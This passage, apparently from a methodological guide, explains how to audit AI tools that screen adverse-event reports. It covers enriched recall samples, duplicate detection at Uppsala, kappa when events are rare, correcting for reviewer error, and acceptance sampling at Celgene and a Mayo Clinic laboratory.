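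Enrichment can also change how people label. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators tend to answer "negative" more often when positives are rare, and so miss more of them; the bias reverses when positives are common. Annotators who see the same mix tend to make the same errors, so adding more of them may not help much. If an annotator and the software both miss an event, the recall calculation leaves it out and overstates the software's recall.

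### Pregnancy reports: one sample for recall, another for precision

E2B, the international format for sending adverse-event reports between organisations, has no dedicated field for pregnancy. The Uppsala rules check several structured fields for signs of one and ignore free text. They first rule out reports unlikely to concern a pregnancy, then flag any remaining report that meets at least one inclusion rule. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Pregnancy algorithm* explains that the rules cover a mother's exposure to a medicine before or during pregnancy. They do not flag patients over 50, exposure through the father or reports about breastfeeding.

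To measure recall, the evaluators enriched a subsample of VigiBase by removing reports in which a pregnancy was very unlikely. They excluded patients aged 45 or over and male patients aged 18 or over. Annotators then read all 7,874 remaining reports, whether or not the rules had flagged them. The rules had flagged 75% of the 253 pregnancy cases the annotators found, with a 95% interval from 69% to 80%.

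Precision measured on that sample would have been too high, so the evaluators drew a second, random sample of 30,000 reports from the whole database, after removing duplicates. The rules flagged 344 reports, and annotators confirmed 316 of them as pregnancy cases, a precision of 92%. A standard MedDRA search for pregnancy and newborn topics had lower recall (62%) and lower precision (74%).

Together, the two results suggest a prevalence of about 1.4%, since 316 confirmed cases at 75% recall imply about 420 among the 30,000 reports. Annotators would have had to read about 18,000 randomly chosen reports to find 253 cases, so the exclusions saved more than half the work. They also did less harm to recall than adding known positives would have. Because annotators read every remaining report, the 253 cases include difficult ones as well as easy ones.

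The exclusions could still have removed some difficult cases, such as a pregnant woman whom the sender had recorded as a man. If 5% of all pregnancy cases were in the excluded groups and the rules missed every one, recall would be 71% instead of 75%.

The 30,000 random reports cannot fill this gap. Annotators read only those that the rules or the MedDRA search had flagged, so they would not have seen a pregnancy that both searches missed. If the centre tested its seizure software this way, it would avoid most of the reading and get a sound estimate of precision, but it would still need another sample to estimate recall.

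Recall also depended on the report's format, and was 91% for reports in E2B format. Uppsala Monitoring Centre sensibly gives users both figures, because 75% is too low an estimate for someone who works mainly with E2B reports, and 91% is too high for someone with many older reports.

### Duplicate reports: positives from other organisations

A duplicate detector judges pairs of reports, and the 26.9 million drug reports in VigiBase (January 2023 version, without COVID-19 vaccines) form about 360 trillion pairs. In *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025) call collecting duplicates by random sampling intractable. Their new drug model found 54 duplicates in 20.5 billion random pairs, or about one in 380 million.

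They could still measure precision by running each model on random pairs until it had flagged 100, then having a doctor judge whether those pairs were duplicates. The doctor confirmed 54 for the new drug model, 92 for a separate vaccine model and 41 for the older program, which had been in use for over a decade. The improvement from 41% to 54% is uncertain. If the two sets of 100 pairs are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 27 percentage points.

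Those 100 pairs cannot be used to estimate a model's recall, because a duplicate the model did not flag could never enter the set. Comparing two models is easier. Barrett and colleagues gave the old and new models the same sequence of random pairs, and the new one found 2.63 duplicates per billion pairs while the old one found 1.85. The new model therefore seems to find about 40% more. The comparison does not show whether it finds most of the duplicates or only a small share, since both models may miss the same ones.

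To measure recall, the team used duplicates that other organisations had confirmed. The FDA supplied two sets. One had 131 usable pairs from case series that at least two reviewers had checked, and the other had 555 pairs that the FDA's own duplicate detector had found and one reviewer had confirmed. British, Spanish and Dutch authorities helped the team obtain about 10,000 more pairs of drug reports. The team kept half of each set for the final test.

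The new drug model's recall ranged from 40% to 86% across the test sets, compared with 24% to 53% for the old program. This range is too wide to be due to chance, because even for a set of about 65 pairs, such as the test half of the smaller FDA set, the margin of error is only about 12 percentage points. The sets contain different kinds of duplicate, and nobody knows which set's mix is closest to VigiBase's.

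Positives from outside sources also bring biases. The 555 FDA pairs may be easier to detect than average, since a similar program had already found them. Many of the European pairs came from a field in which the sender gives a case's earlier identification number, and the new model uses the same field as evidence. Such links are common in those test sets but rare elsewhere, counting in favour of a match in only one of the 100 drug pairs that the model flagged in the random data. The team therefore also calculated recall without this evidence.

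Other features of the sets make recall look too low. National centres often have details that VigiBase lacks, so even a human reader with only the VigiBase version could not recognise some of the confirmed duplicates. The team may also have linked some FDA pairs to the wrong VigiBase reports. The outside sets contain no pairs of distinct cases, so they cannot measure precision.

Precision in a single country can differ greatly from overall precision. The team ran both drug models on every pair of reports from three countries and had the doctor judge 15 flagged pairs for each model in each country. In one African country with 19,042 reports, the old program flagged 42,933 pairs. None of the 15 judged was a duplicate, so the program's precision there was probably below 18% by the zero-error formula. Removing its suspected duplicates would have deleted 5,679 reports, or 30% of the country's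 total. The new model flagged 409 pairs, and 6 of the 15 judged were duplicates. Removing its suspected duplicates would have deleted 286 reports.

### Reading the errors one by one

An error rate counts a harmless miss and a disastrous one equally. Norén and colleagues propose adding "structured case-level examination", in which reviewers systematically study individual cases alongside the statistics. In the pregnancy study, most misses occurred because earlier processing had failed to map specific pregnancy terms to MedDRA. A programmer can fix that without changing the rules. The next most common cause was that only the free text mentioned the pregnancy, which the rules cannot detect. False alarms came mainly from treatments given after birth, events that are not specific to pregnancy, and wrongly coded information.

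Reviewers looked at correct and incorrect decisions the duplicate detector made on the test set. The new model's mistakes tended to involve unusual cases, such as two distinct patients with many of the same adverse events. Many false alarms in the precision sample were pairs of reports that the doctor considered related in some other way. A reader may still want to see such pairs together, but merging them would be wrong.

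Meldau and colleagues made the most formal examination. A specialist who did not know the model's detailed design used a prewritten guideline to review the 13 narratives in which the model had missed a name. The leaked words could identify a person directly in one narrative, and in combination with other details in two others. The remaining ten leaks, mostly initials and fragments, were unlikely to identify anyone.

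The specialist also read the 156 narratives in which the model had masked something other than a name. He judged each masked version first. After seeing the hidden words, he concluded that 20% of these narratives, or about one in 160 of all narratives in the test, had lost clinically relevant information. The damage was therefore small for this purpose, even though the model's precision was only 55%.

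This kind of review also helps in choosing between detectors. Norén and colleagues argue that performance targets should reflect the consequences of each kind of error. Adding hand-written rules to the name-masking model raised recall from 87% to 88% and lowered precision from 55% to 26%. In the test narratives, the rules caught two or three more names and masked about 320 more words by mistake. Adding them is worthwhile only if leaking a name word is more than 100 times as harmful as masking a word that isn't a name, which is conceivable for a patient's full name but hard to defend for a stray initial.

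Thirteen narratives are too few to show whether some groups of people are at greater risk. The only full name that the model missed was of Indian origin. When the team replaced it with other names, including Indian ones, the model caught nearly all of them. It also caught the missed name when the team moved it to another narrative. The combination of name and context seems to have caused the error, but the team could not tell whether recall varies systematically with the kind of name.

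## FDA report narratives: how far experts agree on the right answer

Two qualified people who read the same FDA report often label it differently, but the calculations so far assume that the expert who checks the software is right. The expert's mistakes shift an estimate of precision by a few percentage points, but in a count of missed events they can outnumber the actual misses.

### A physician and a linguist read 122 narratives

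For *Automatically Recognizing Medication and Adverse Event Information*, Polepalli Ramesh, Belknap and colleagues (2014) retyped 150 original FAERS narratives from scanned pages. A team of five, including two physicians and a linguist, used 28 randomly chosen narratives to agree on a written guideline. The linguist and one physician then independently marked every drug, dose, adverse event and similar detail in the other 122. The second physician settled their disagreements.

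For adverse events, the two annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 when a match required exactly the same words, and 0.93 when one shared word was enough. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

About 80% of the 2,955 disputed words had been marked by only one of the two annotators. Some of these disagreements were slips, but others came from questions the guideline had not settled. For example, one narrative mentioned an "allergy" that had prevented a treatment. The linguist left it unmarked because it belonged to the patient's history, the first physician put it under other symptoms and diseases, and the second physician labeled it an adverse event. The guideline also defined an adverse event as harm directly caused by the drug, so the annotators had to judge causes as well as find events.

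The team trained a program on these labels and scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It scored 0.73 on the labels both annotators agreed on, but 0.65 on the full set, which included the second physician's decisions. The agreed set lacked about 11% of the adverse events in the full set, presumably the harder ones. An auditor who drops disputed reports from a test will likewise make the software look better than it is.

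### Cohen's kappa when events are rare

Suppose two reviewers at the safety centre each read the same 1,000 random reports. Both find the event in 15 reports and both find none in 975. Each also finds it in five reports where the other does not. They agree on 99% of the reports, but they would agree on most of them by chance, because each answers "absent" 98% of the time. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

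κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_e is 0.02² + 0.98², or 0.9608, and kappa is (0.99 − 0.9608) / 0.0392, or 0.74. If half the reports had contained the event, p_e would have been 0.5, and the same 99% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.98.

Kappa can therefore change a lot even when the reviewers' accuracy stays the same. The table assumes two reviewers who each miss 5% of real events, wrongly find an event in 1% of event-free reports, and make their mistakes independently.

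| Reports they read | Share with the event | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half with the event | 50% | 94.3% | 0.89 |
| Flagged reports | 72% | 92.6% | 0.83 |
| Whole file | 2% | 97.9% | 0.62 |
| Unflagged reports | 0.2% | 98.0% | 0.15 |

The reviewers agree most often on the unflagged reports, even though kappa is lowest there. An auditor who required a kappa of 0.6 would accept this pair of reviewers for the whole file but reject them for the unflagged reports. Percent agreement is no better as a test, because two reviewers who answered "absent" for every report without reading any would agree perfectly.

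Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, compared language-model-assisted assessments with an expert standard on the Naranjo scale, ten scored questions about whether a drug caused an event. Agreement was 96.8% on both the timing and objective-evidence questions, but kappa was 0.49 for timing and 0.92 for objective evidence. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 94% for timing and 59% for objective evidence.

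Publishing the four counts behind the kappa is safest, because readers can then calculate what they need. For phrases marked in a text, *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* recommends F1 between the two annotators instead of kappa. F1 leaves out the cases where both annotators say "absent", which can't be counted sensibly when any string of words could have been marked. In the example of 1,000 reports, F1 is 30/40, or 0.75.

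### Did the drug cause it?

Experts agree less about causes. In *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), all FDA staff, cite an earlier finding that human adjudicators fully agreed on a yes-or-no judgement of causality in only about 61% of cases.

Three other recent projects tested language models on related questions. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the drug most likely to have caused the event. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested their ratings of how likely each drug was to have caused the event, on a scale from "certain" to "unlikely" with two more categories for inadequate information.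 *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) used the Naranjo scale, as Lopez and colleagues later did. All four teams rebuilt their cases from coded FAERS fields, so neither the experts nor the models read the original narratives.

| Study | Reports | Who set the standard | How they settled disputes | Result against the standard |
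|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | 50 | Three clinical pharmacy experts | Majority vote, or a fourth expert if all three differed | Models chose an accepted suspect in 87–92% of usable cases |
| Ha and colleagues | 55 | Three drug-safety experts | Majority vote, or a fourth expert | Kappa 0.37–0.64 |
| Heckmann and colleagues | 723 | Three master's students and a physician | Group consensus | Same final category in 45% |
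| Lopez and colleagues | 215 | A junior assessor and a senior reviewer | Reconciled scores after the senior review | Same final category in 79% |

Jung's experts reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) of 0.75 over 325 judgements. Ha's experts reached 0.76 over 337, but this adds little independent confirmation because the two teams share members and appear to have used the same 50 core reports.

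The models scored high in Jung's test partly because the experts could name several suspects, and a model scored a hit if it chose any of them. In 28 of the 45 usable cases, there was more than one right answer. The published intervals are also too narrow. The best result, 92%, has an interval of 88% to 95%, which matches a Wilson calculation for 225 independent cases, but the model answered only 45 cases, five times each. With 45 cases, the interval is about 80% to 97%, which includes the four pharmacy students' average of 87%.

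In Ha's test, the experts called 61% of the drugs "unlikely" causes. Always answering "unlikely" would therefore match the experts 61% of the time, with a kappa of zero. The models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 80%, so the weakest combination of model and instruction did worse than that. Even the best-performing combination recognised only 28% of the drugs that the experts had labelled "possible", the category for cases with competing explanations.

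Heckmann's low figure of 45% comes partly from a rule about missing information. The experts scored the timing question 0 in 99% of cases because the treatment dates were missing, while GPT-5.2 often inferred from context that the drug had come first. Neither approach is absurd, but GPT-5.2's did not follow the experts' convention. Agreement on three other questions was 100% because FAERS lacks the relevant information, so both sides always scored 0. The team also raised agreement on the final category to 72% by adjusting a setting that controls the randomness of the model's answers. They guided this adjustment with a score that included the experts' answers, so 72% is not a fair estimate for new, unlabelled reports.

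### A protocol for the reviewers

A centre that wants a defensible standard should start with a written guideline. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025) notes that consistent annotation depends largely on clear guidelines, and that few studies publish theirs. For seizures, the guideline should specify whether to count a seizure from years ago, a "possible seizure", or epilepsy that was the reason for taking the drug. It should also specify how to handle missing dates or diagnoses.

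The reviewers then try the guideline on a pilot sample. Jung's team required a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.50 and no drug on which all three experts gave different answers. The experts failed to meet this requirement on the first five reports. They discussed their differences, met it on five new reports and then began the main review. None of the pilot reports entered the final sample, which is sensible because the reviewers had already discussed them. Five reports is a very small pilot, and the choice of reports also matters. *Structuring medication safety narratives* describes testing an annotation scheme on 30 incident reports selected for their rich narratives. Reviewers who agree on such reports may not agree on a two-line report from a consumer. For a rare event, the pilot should include plenty of flagged reports, since a few random unflagged ones would probably contain no events.

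During the main review, readers should write down their own answers without seeing the software's, rather than choose between existing answers. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked four annotators to choose between the codes that a model and a manufacturer had assigned to FDA device reports. When the annotators had a preference, they chose the model's code for the type of event 88% of the time. Such a choice shows which code is better, but both could be wrong. The comparison also included only reports on which the model and manufacturer disagreed, so it gives no overall error rate for either.

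In Lopez's comparison, the junior assessor scored all 215 reports for the expert standard, then read the models' explanations and assigned the scores that counted as the system's. Part of the 79% agreement may therefore reflect the assessor's own consistency. The senior expert also reviewed the junior's scores instead of scoring the reports independently, which makes mistakes easier to overlook.

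Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. Wu and colleagues warn against uncritical acceptance of AI output but do not measure how often it happens. If the centre's reviewers saw the software's answers and accepted half of its mistakes, they would confirm 350 of the 700 false alarms and overlook 100 of the 200 missed events. Precision would then appear to be 86% instead of 72%, and recall 96% instead of 90%. To prevent this, the centre can hide the flags and scores from reviewers and mix flagged and unflagged reports together.

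Two reviewers should read each report separately if the budget allows, and a third should decide the disputed ones, ideally without knowing who gave which answer. A majority vote keeps the three opinions separate. Discussion can uncover a fact that one reviewer missed, but it can also let the most senior or stubborn person win. If the reviewers discuss cases, they should keep a record of their original answers so that the auditor can calculate agreement.

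Finally, reviewers need a way to mark a report as undecidable. Jung's experts could not choose a suspect in five of the 50 cases, because every recorded drug start date came after the event. All of these dates were the first of the month, so the true day was probably unknown. The team left these cases out of the hit rate. In a small pilot by Wu and colleagues, a language model judged ambiguous cases to be assessable when human reviewers would not.

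Leaving undecidable reports out of the unflagged sample can change the estimated recall a great deal. In a sample of 1,460, each report represents about 67 in the centre's file. If three reports contained missed events and two more were undecidable, the estimated recall would be 90% without the undecidable reports and 84% if both were counted as missed events. The auditor should give both figures.

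### Mistakes that survive double review

Having two people review each item and a third settle disputes can still leave errors. Bannach-Brown, Przybyła and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review*, used this method to screen thousands of article abstracts for relevance to animal studies of depression. They then trained a model on the results and reread the 75 abstracts in the main set where its score differed most from the human decision. The human reviewers had been wrong on 47 of them, excluding 36 relevant articles and including 11 irrelevant ones.

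In a separate set of 1,251 abstracts, the team found that the reviewers had excluded eight of the 163 relevant articles, so by this count double review missed 4.9%. The true share could be higher, because the team reread only abstracts on which the model and the reviewers disagreed and could not find mistakes that both had made. It could also be lower, because the person who reread them probably knew that the model disagreed with the label and may have trusted the model too much.

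Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, guarded against that second problem by having two experts relabel disputed examples without seeing the original label or the models' answer. The examples came from four general text benchmarks, where language models had identified doubtful labels. Between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, so some apparent model errors were labeling errors. However, this check also cannot find errors that the labels and the models share.

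Reviewers may do even worse when events are rare, because of the tendency to answer "negative" mentioned earlier, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Only about one in 490 of the centre's unflagged reports contains a real event, so a full-time reader would come across one every two weeks. Relevant items were much more common for Bannach-Brown's reviewers, at about one abstract in eight, so a 5% miss rate may be optimistic for the centre.

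An auditor can estimate how often a reviewer misses events by planting reports with known events among those under review. If the reviewer finds 57 of 60, the estimated miss rate is 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 2% to 14%. The planted reports should include awkwardly worded events and be few enough that the event stays rare.

### Correcting for reviewer error

Suppose the centre's reviewers miss 5% of real events and wrongly find an event in 1% of event-free reports. Among unflagged reports, where the true rate is about 0.2%, they will report an event in

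0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.01 = 0.0119,

or about 1.2% of reports. The measured false omission rate is six times the true one, and more than four in five of the apparent misses are reviewer mistakes. Scaled up to the whole file, they would count about 1,160 missed events instead of 200. If the same reviewers also checked the flagged reports, estimated recall would be about 60%, although the software's true recall is 90%.

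The effect on precision is much smaller. The reviewers would confirm 1,717 of the 2,500 flagged reports instead of 1,800, so precision would appear to be 69% instead of 72%.

If the auditor knows the reviewers' error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction can undo the distortion. Let m be the measured share of reports with the event, Se the share of real events that reviewers recognise, and Sp the share of event-free reports that they correctly call event-free. The corrected share is

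q = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the unflagged reports, this gives (0.01188 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.2%, as it should. For the flagged reports, it corrects 68.7% back to 72%.

The correction is unstable when m is close to 1 − Sp, the rate at which reviewers wrongly find events, because the numerator is then a small difference between two uncertain numbers. In a sample of 1,460 unflagged reports, the reviewers would mark about 17 on average. In about one sample in four, they would mark 14 or fewer by chance, and the corrected rate would be negative. The correction is also unstable when reviewers do little better than guess, because Se + Sp is then close to 1 and the denominator is close to zero.

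A small error in the assumed values can do as much harm. If the auditor assumed that reviewers wrongly found events in 1.1% of event-free reports instead of 1%, the corrected false omission rate would drop from 0.2% to 0.09%. At 1.2%, it would be negative. To measure a 1% rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would need about 38,000 reports known to be event-free. The same uncertainty barely affects precision, which would still be about 72% after correction even if the auditor assumed 2% instead of 1%.

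For unflagged reports, it is much better to have a second person reread every report that the first has marked. In the sample of 1,460, this adds only about 17 readings. If the two readers' mistakes are independent, the share of reports that both mark is 0.19%, very close to the true share. Mistakes caused by a confusing narrative will not be independent, so a third reader should look at any doubtful reports.

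In the study of suicides during the pandemic, reviewers found no missed cases in a sample of 250 narratives. This suggests that they rarely mistook other narratives for cases, because reviewers who did so 1% of the time would have only about an 8% chance of finding no apparent misses in a sample that size. The sample cannot show whether they overlooked real cases.

### One reader or two

Rereading the marked reports does not find events that the first reader overlooked. A second person would have to read all 1,460 reports to find those. The sample contains about three real misses, and a reader with a 5% miss rate would overlook 0.15 of them on average, so the second reader's time would be better spent on another 1,460 unflagged reports. If reviewers overlooked 30% of the planted events, the case for a full second reading would be stronger, though the auditor could also divide the measured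 rate by 0.7 to correct for this.

For flagged reports, whether to use one reader or two depends on the budget. A second reader halves the number of reports the team can cover, which increases chance variation, but removes most of the 3-point error caused by reviewer mistakes. Having a single reader cover more reports does not reduce that error. The table combines both errors into a typical total error for the centre's precision, assuming independent mistakes and ignoring the few extra readings by a third person.

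| Total readings | Each report read once | Half as many reports, each read twice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 276 | 4.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 1.9 points |

With only 100 readings, covering more reports is better than reviewing each one twice. By 276 readings, the number the sample-size formula gave for a 5-point margin, double review is slightly better.

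A compromise that takes less work is to have one person read every report and a second read a random sample of them. A third person settles their disagreements, which gives the auditor rough values of Se and Sp for the correction. The sample must be large enough, and the auditor has to count every kind of disagreement. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, one clinician annotated each hospital report, and a second also annotated ten of them. They agreed on 92.1% of the 443 questions that both had answered. For another 139 questions, they disagreed about whether the question was relevant. If these count as disagreements, agreement drops to 70%.

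## Pass-or-fail sampling at Celgene and in a clinical laboratory

After reviewers agree on what counts as a correct answer, someone has to decide how many errors are acceptable. Most of the audits described so far ended with an estimate and an interval. Manufacturers often need to know only whether a batch passes or fails, so they use acceptance sampling. An inspector reviews n items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if at most c of them are defective. Chance can cause a bad batch to pass or a good one to fail. The choice of n and c determines how often each happens, but an auditor who takes both numbers from a published table may never learn these risks.

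### Celgene's two tests

In 2019, Celgene, an American drug company, described how it had validated software for processing adverse-event reports. Regulators had not yet said how companies should validate AI for this work, so Celgene's team adapted a procedure from factory inspection. The software predated today's large language models, but the procedure would work the same way with any model.

The team chose 20,000 case reports from 2015 and 2016, aiming for a wide range of countries, products and events. Staff labelled the relevant information in each report using a dictionary of 122 concepts, and these labels usually served as the reference standard. Developers then trained separate programs, called cognitive services, for tasks such as finding the suspect drug or deciding whether a case was serious. They used 80% of the reports for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

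A service first had to reach an F1 score of 75%. In terms of precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The safety centre's software, with a precision of 72% and a recall of 90%, has an F1 of 80% and would clear this threshold. Some programs that miss many events would also clear it. A program that flagged 1,200 of the centre's 2,000 true events and nothing else would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of exactly 75%.

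Services that reached the threshold went on to acceptance sampling under ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, an American standard for inspecting goods. The team chose it because the FDA recognised it and it met the agency's manufacturing rules, which require a representative sample, statistical confidence and a specification set in advance. Staff could also apply it without complicated statistics. They had previously reviewed every item in this second test, but that took too long.

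The standard's table gives the sample size and the permitted number of errors for a given batch size, inspection level and acceptance quality limit (AQL), which is roughly the highest error rate that counts as satisfactory. Celgene set the AQL at 4% and used inspection level II, the usual choice, because it had no track record with these services. If a batch had fewer than 150 items, staff reviewed all of them and applied the same 4% limit. If a service failed, its developers adjusted it and submitted it again.

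In the end, 126 services passed: 43 for spontaneous reports, 45 for clinical-trial cases and 38 for cases from the medical literature.

### Ten errors in 125

According to a textbook chapter, *Attribute Sampling Plans*, Z1.4 is based on the US Department of Defense standard *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) and kept its central tables. For a batch of 1,201 to 3,200 items at level II and an AQL of 4%, the inspector reviews 125 items, and the batch passes if they contain no more than 10 errors.

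If a share p of the outputs are wrong, the number of errors in the sample follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to c.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The table compares Celgene's plan with one that requires 74 reviews and allows no errors.

| True error rate | Chance of passing: 125 reviewed, up to 10 errors | Chance of passing: 74 reviewed, no errors |
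|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 48% |
| 2% | over 99.9% | 22% |
| 4% | 99% | 5% |
| 6% | 87% | 1% |
| 8% | 58% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 12% | 10% | under 0.1% |

A batch with 8% errors, twice the AQL, passes more than half the time, so passing is poor evidence that the error rate is below 4%. By the zero-error formula, 74 reviews without an error would support that claim at 95% confidence. A sample of 125 would also support it, but only with at most one error.

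The plans differ so much because they limit different risks. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the producer's risk as the chance of rejecting a batch whose error rate equals the AQL. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch with some higher error rate that the buyer considers unacceptable. Celgene's plan has a producer's risk of about 1%, which favors developers. The 74-item plan limits the consumer's risk to 5% at an error rate of 4%, but a service with only 1% errors fails it more than half the time.

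An operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true error rate. Each of the two right-hand columns in the table gives points on such a curve. The military standard includes the curves for its sampling plans. For this sampling plan, the chance of passing is 95% at an error rate of 4.94%, 50% at 8.53% and 10% at 12.3%. A validation plan that specifies "AQL 4%" should also give these figures, since many readers will assume that 4% is the worst rate likely to pass.

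A pass-or-fail result also leaves out how many errors were found. A sample of 125 passes with either no errors or ten, but the upper bound on the error rate is 2.4% in the first case and about 13% in the second. Reporting the number of errors as well takes no extra work.

Sampling is less likely to catch a high error rate in smaller batches. For 151 to 280 items, the standard calls for a sample of 32 and accepts up to three errors. A service with 200 outputs, 16 of them wrong (again 8%), passes about three times in four. Celgene avoids this problem in batches under 150 by reviewing every output. A service with 149 outputs and 12 errors would therefore certainly fail, but it would probably pass if it had slightly more outputs and the same error rate.

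### Why Celgene called the errors minor

The 4% limit came from a common convention that allows 0% for critical defects, 2.5% for major ones and 4% for minor ones. Celgene classed wrong outputs as minor because drug-safety professionals had taken part throughout development and because a service went to acceptance sampling only after it had reached a certain accuracy, measured by F1 score.

Both reasons concern how likely errors are. The military standard classifies defects by the harm they do. A critical defect makes a product hazardous, a major one is likely to make it fail or become much less usable, and a minor one makes little practical difference. By that test, a misspelling of the reporter's name would be minor, but marking a serious case as non-serious might not be, because the company could then report it to regulators too late. The standard allows a separate AQL for each group of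 defects, so Celgene could have set a stricter limit for the more consequential services.

With an AQL of 2.5%, the same 125 items may contain at most seven errors to pass. A service with 8% errors then passes 21% of the time instead of 58%, while one with 4% errors still passes 87% of the time.

Celgene had another safeguard. In routine use, a professional would check the services' output and send corrections to the developers. An error that someone will probably catch does less harm, which is a better argument for the minor class than either of the team's reasons. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* notes that the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 would also tie the evidence required to the consequences of an error.

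### Only the matches were sampled

The most important limitation of Celgene's acceptance sample is that the batch contained only true positives, meaning outputs on which the service and the reference label agreed. A reviewer counted an error when both were wrong.

If the safety centre tested its software this way on reports that already had labels, the batch would be the 1,800 reports that both the software and the labels marked as containing the event. Reviewers would read 125 of them and, if the labels were right, find no errors. The batch would exclude the 700 false alarms and the 200 missed events, so the sample could not be used to estimate precision or recall.

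Celgene's team chose this design because it took the true positives as its measure of whether a service produced good output, and it had found that its labels were not always reliable. Some included a stray space or were affected by a misspelling or line break. The labelling dictionary changed during the project, and annotators had their own habits. Where labels were missing, developers sometimes generated them with a simple script, such as one that highlighted the word "patient". A service trained on such labels can learn their mistakes, which will then be counted as successes in a comparison with the same labels, but a person reading the matches can find them.

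Celgene's reviewers examined disagreements earlier, during development, when a drug-safety professional read every false positive and false negative in the test data. For services that gave a yes-or-no answer, the professional also read all the true negatives, where any event missed by both the service and the label would appear. This review was meant to measure the services accurately, explain recurring errors to the developers and make failure in the later acceptance test less likely.

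However, only the second stage limited the number of errors. Missed events affected the decision only through F1, which is compatible with a recall of 60%. For services that extracted phrases from text, an event that the service missed and the label omitted affected neither F1 nor the acceptance sample. The feedback may also have inflated F1, because a score on test data becomes less trustworthy once developers have used the errors in those data to improve the program.

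One of Celgene's examples shows the risk of sampling only matches. Most of the training data for the service that identified the reporter's country came from the United States, and the service could not recognise other countries. The team noticed this during development and retrained the service before final approval. If they had not noticed, the acceptance sample probably would not have revealed the problem, because the matches would have been reports that the service and the labels both called American, and nearly all would have been correct.

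A company could keep Celgene's check of the matches and add two more samples, one from the reports the software flagged and one from those it didn't. Each sample would need its own error limit, because the 4% that is reasonable for flagged reports would be far too high for unflagged ones. Among the centre's 97,500 unflagged reports, 4% would be 3,900 missed events, nearly twice as many as the file contains.

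### One batch or a series

Factories use these tables for a stream of batches from the same supplier, which is their main purpose according to the military standard. The standard also requires inspectors to change plans as results come in. If two batches fail within a run of five or fewer, inspectors move to tightened inspection, which allows at most eight errors in a sample of 125 instead of ten. They return to the normal plan after five consecutive batches pass.

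These switching rules provide much of the buyer's protection. Under the normal plan alone, a supplier whose batches always had 8% errors would have 58% of them accepted. With switching, it would be under tightened inspection nearly all the time, and by the formula in *Attribute Sampling Plans* about 33% of its batches would pass in the long run. The rules would make little difference to a supplier with 4% errors. According to the chapter, people who use the tables without the switching rules lose these benefits.

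A Celgene service was closer to a single batch, because the team could approve it for use after it passed once. The team proposed relaxing inspection for services with a good record and tightening it after repeated failures, but that would help only with later versions. Under the military standard, users with isolated batches should consult the curves and choose a plan that limits the chance of accepting a batch with a stated unacceptable error rate. To pass services with 4% errors 95% of the time and services with 8% errors only 10% of the time, Celgene would have needed samples of just under 300 items, with up to 17 errors allowed.

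Retesting weakens the protection further. If all 126 services had an error rate of 8% and were tested with the 125-item plan, about 73 would pass at the first attempt. If the rest were then retested after adjustments that made no difference, about 104 would have passed by the second. Celgene's team recognised this danger and recommended a limit on retests.

### Negative results in a clinical laboratory

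A laboratory at the Mayo Clinic samples the cases its system classifies as negative. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory looks for the few cancer cells that can remain after treatment for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. An instrument measures markers on about a million cells per case, a neural network sorts the cells into normal and abnormal, and a technologist reviews and corrects the result.

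The laboratory worries more about missed cancer than about false alarms because a technologist can examine the cells that the network labeled abnormal and correct any mistakes, but an abnormal cell labeled normal could be anywhere among the rest. The same reasoning applies to adverse-event reports.

The laboratory reports about 74 negative cases a month, or 444 in a six-month cycle. Each month it selects 14 of them at random for a second expert review, or 84 per cycle. The cycle passes if at most one of the 84 turns out to be positive. A second false negative triggers an investigation, which could lead to changes in the workflow or retraining of the network. The aim is to be 95% confident that at least 95% of the negative results are right.

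Since 84 is a large part of 444, the laboratory used the hypergeometric distribution, which takes into account that reviewers do not draw the same case twice. If D of the N cases are false negatives, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(D, k) C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n), summed from k = 0 to c.

If 23 of the 444 cases (5.2%) are false negatives, the batch's chance of passing is 4.7%, so the plan works as the laboratory intended. The binomial formula, which ignores the size of the batch, would have required 93 reviews.

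| False negatives among 444 cases | Share | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 96% |
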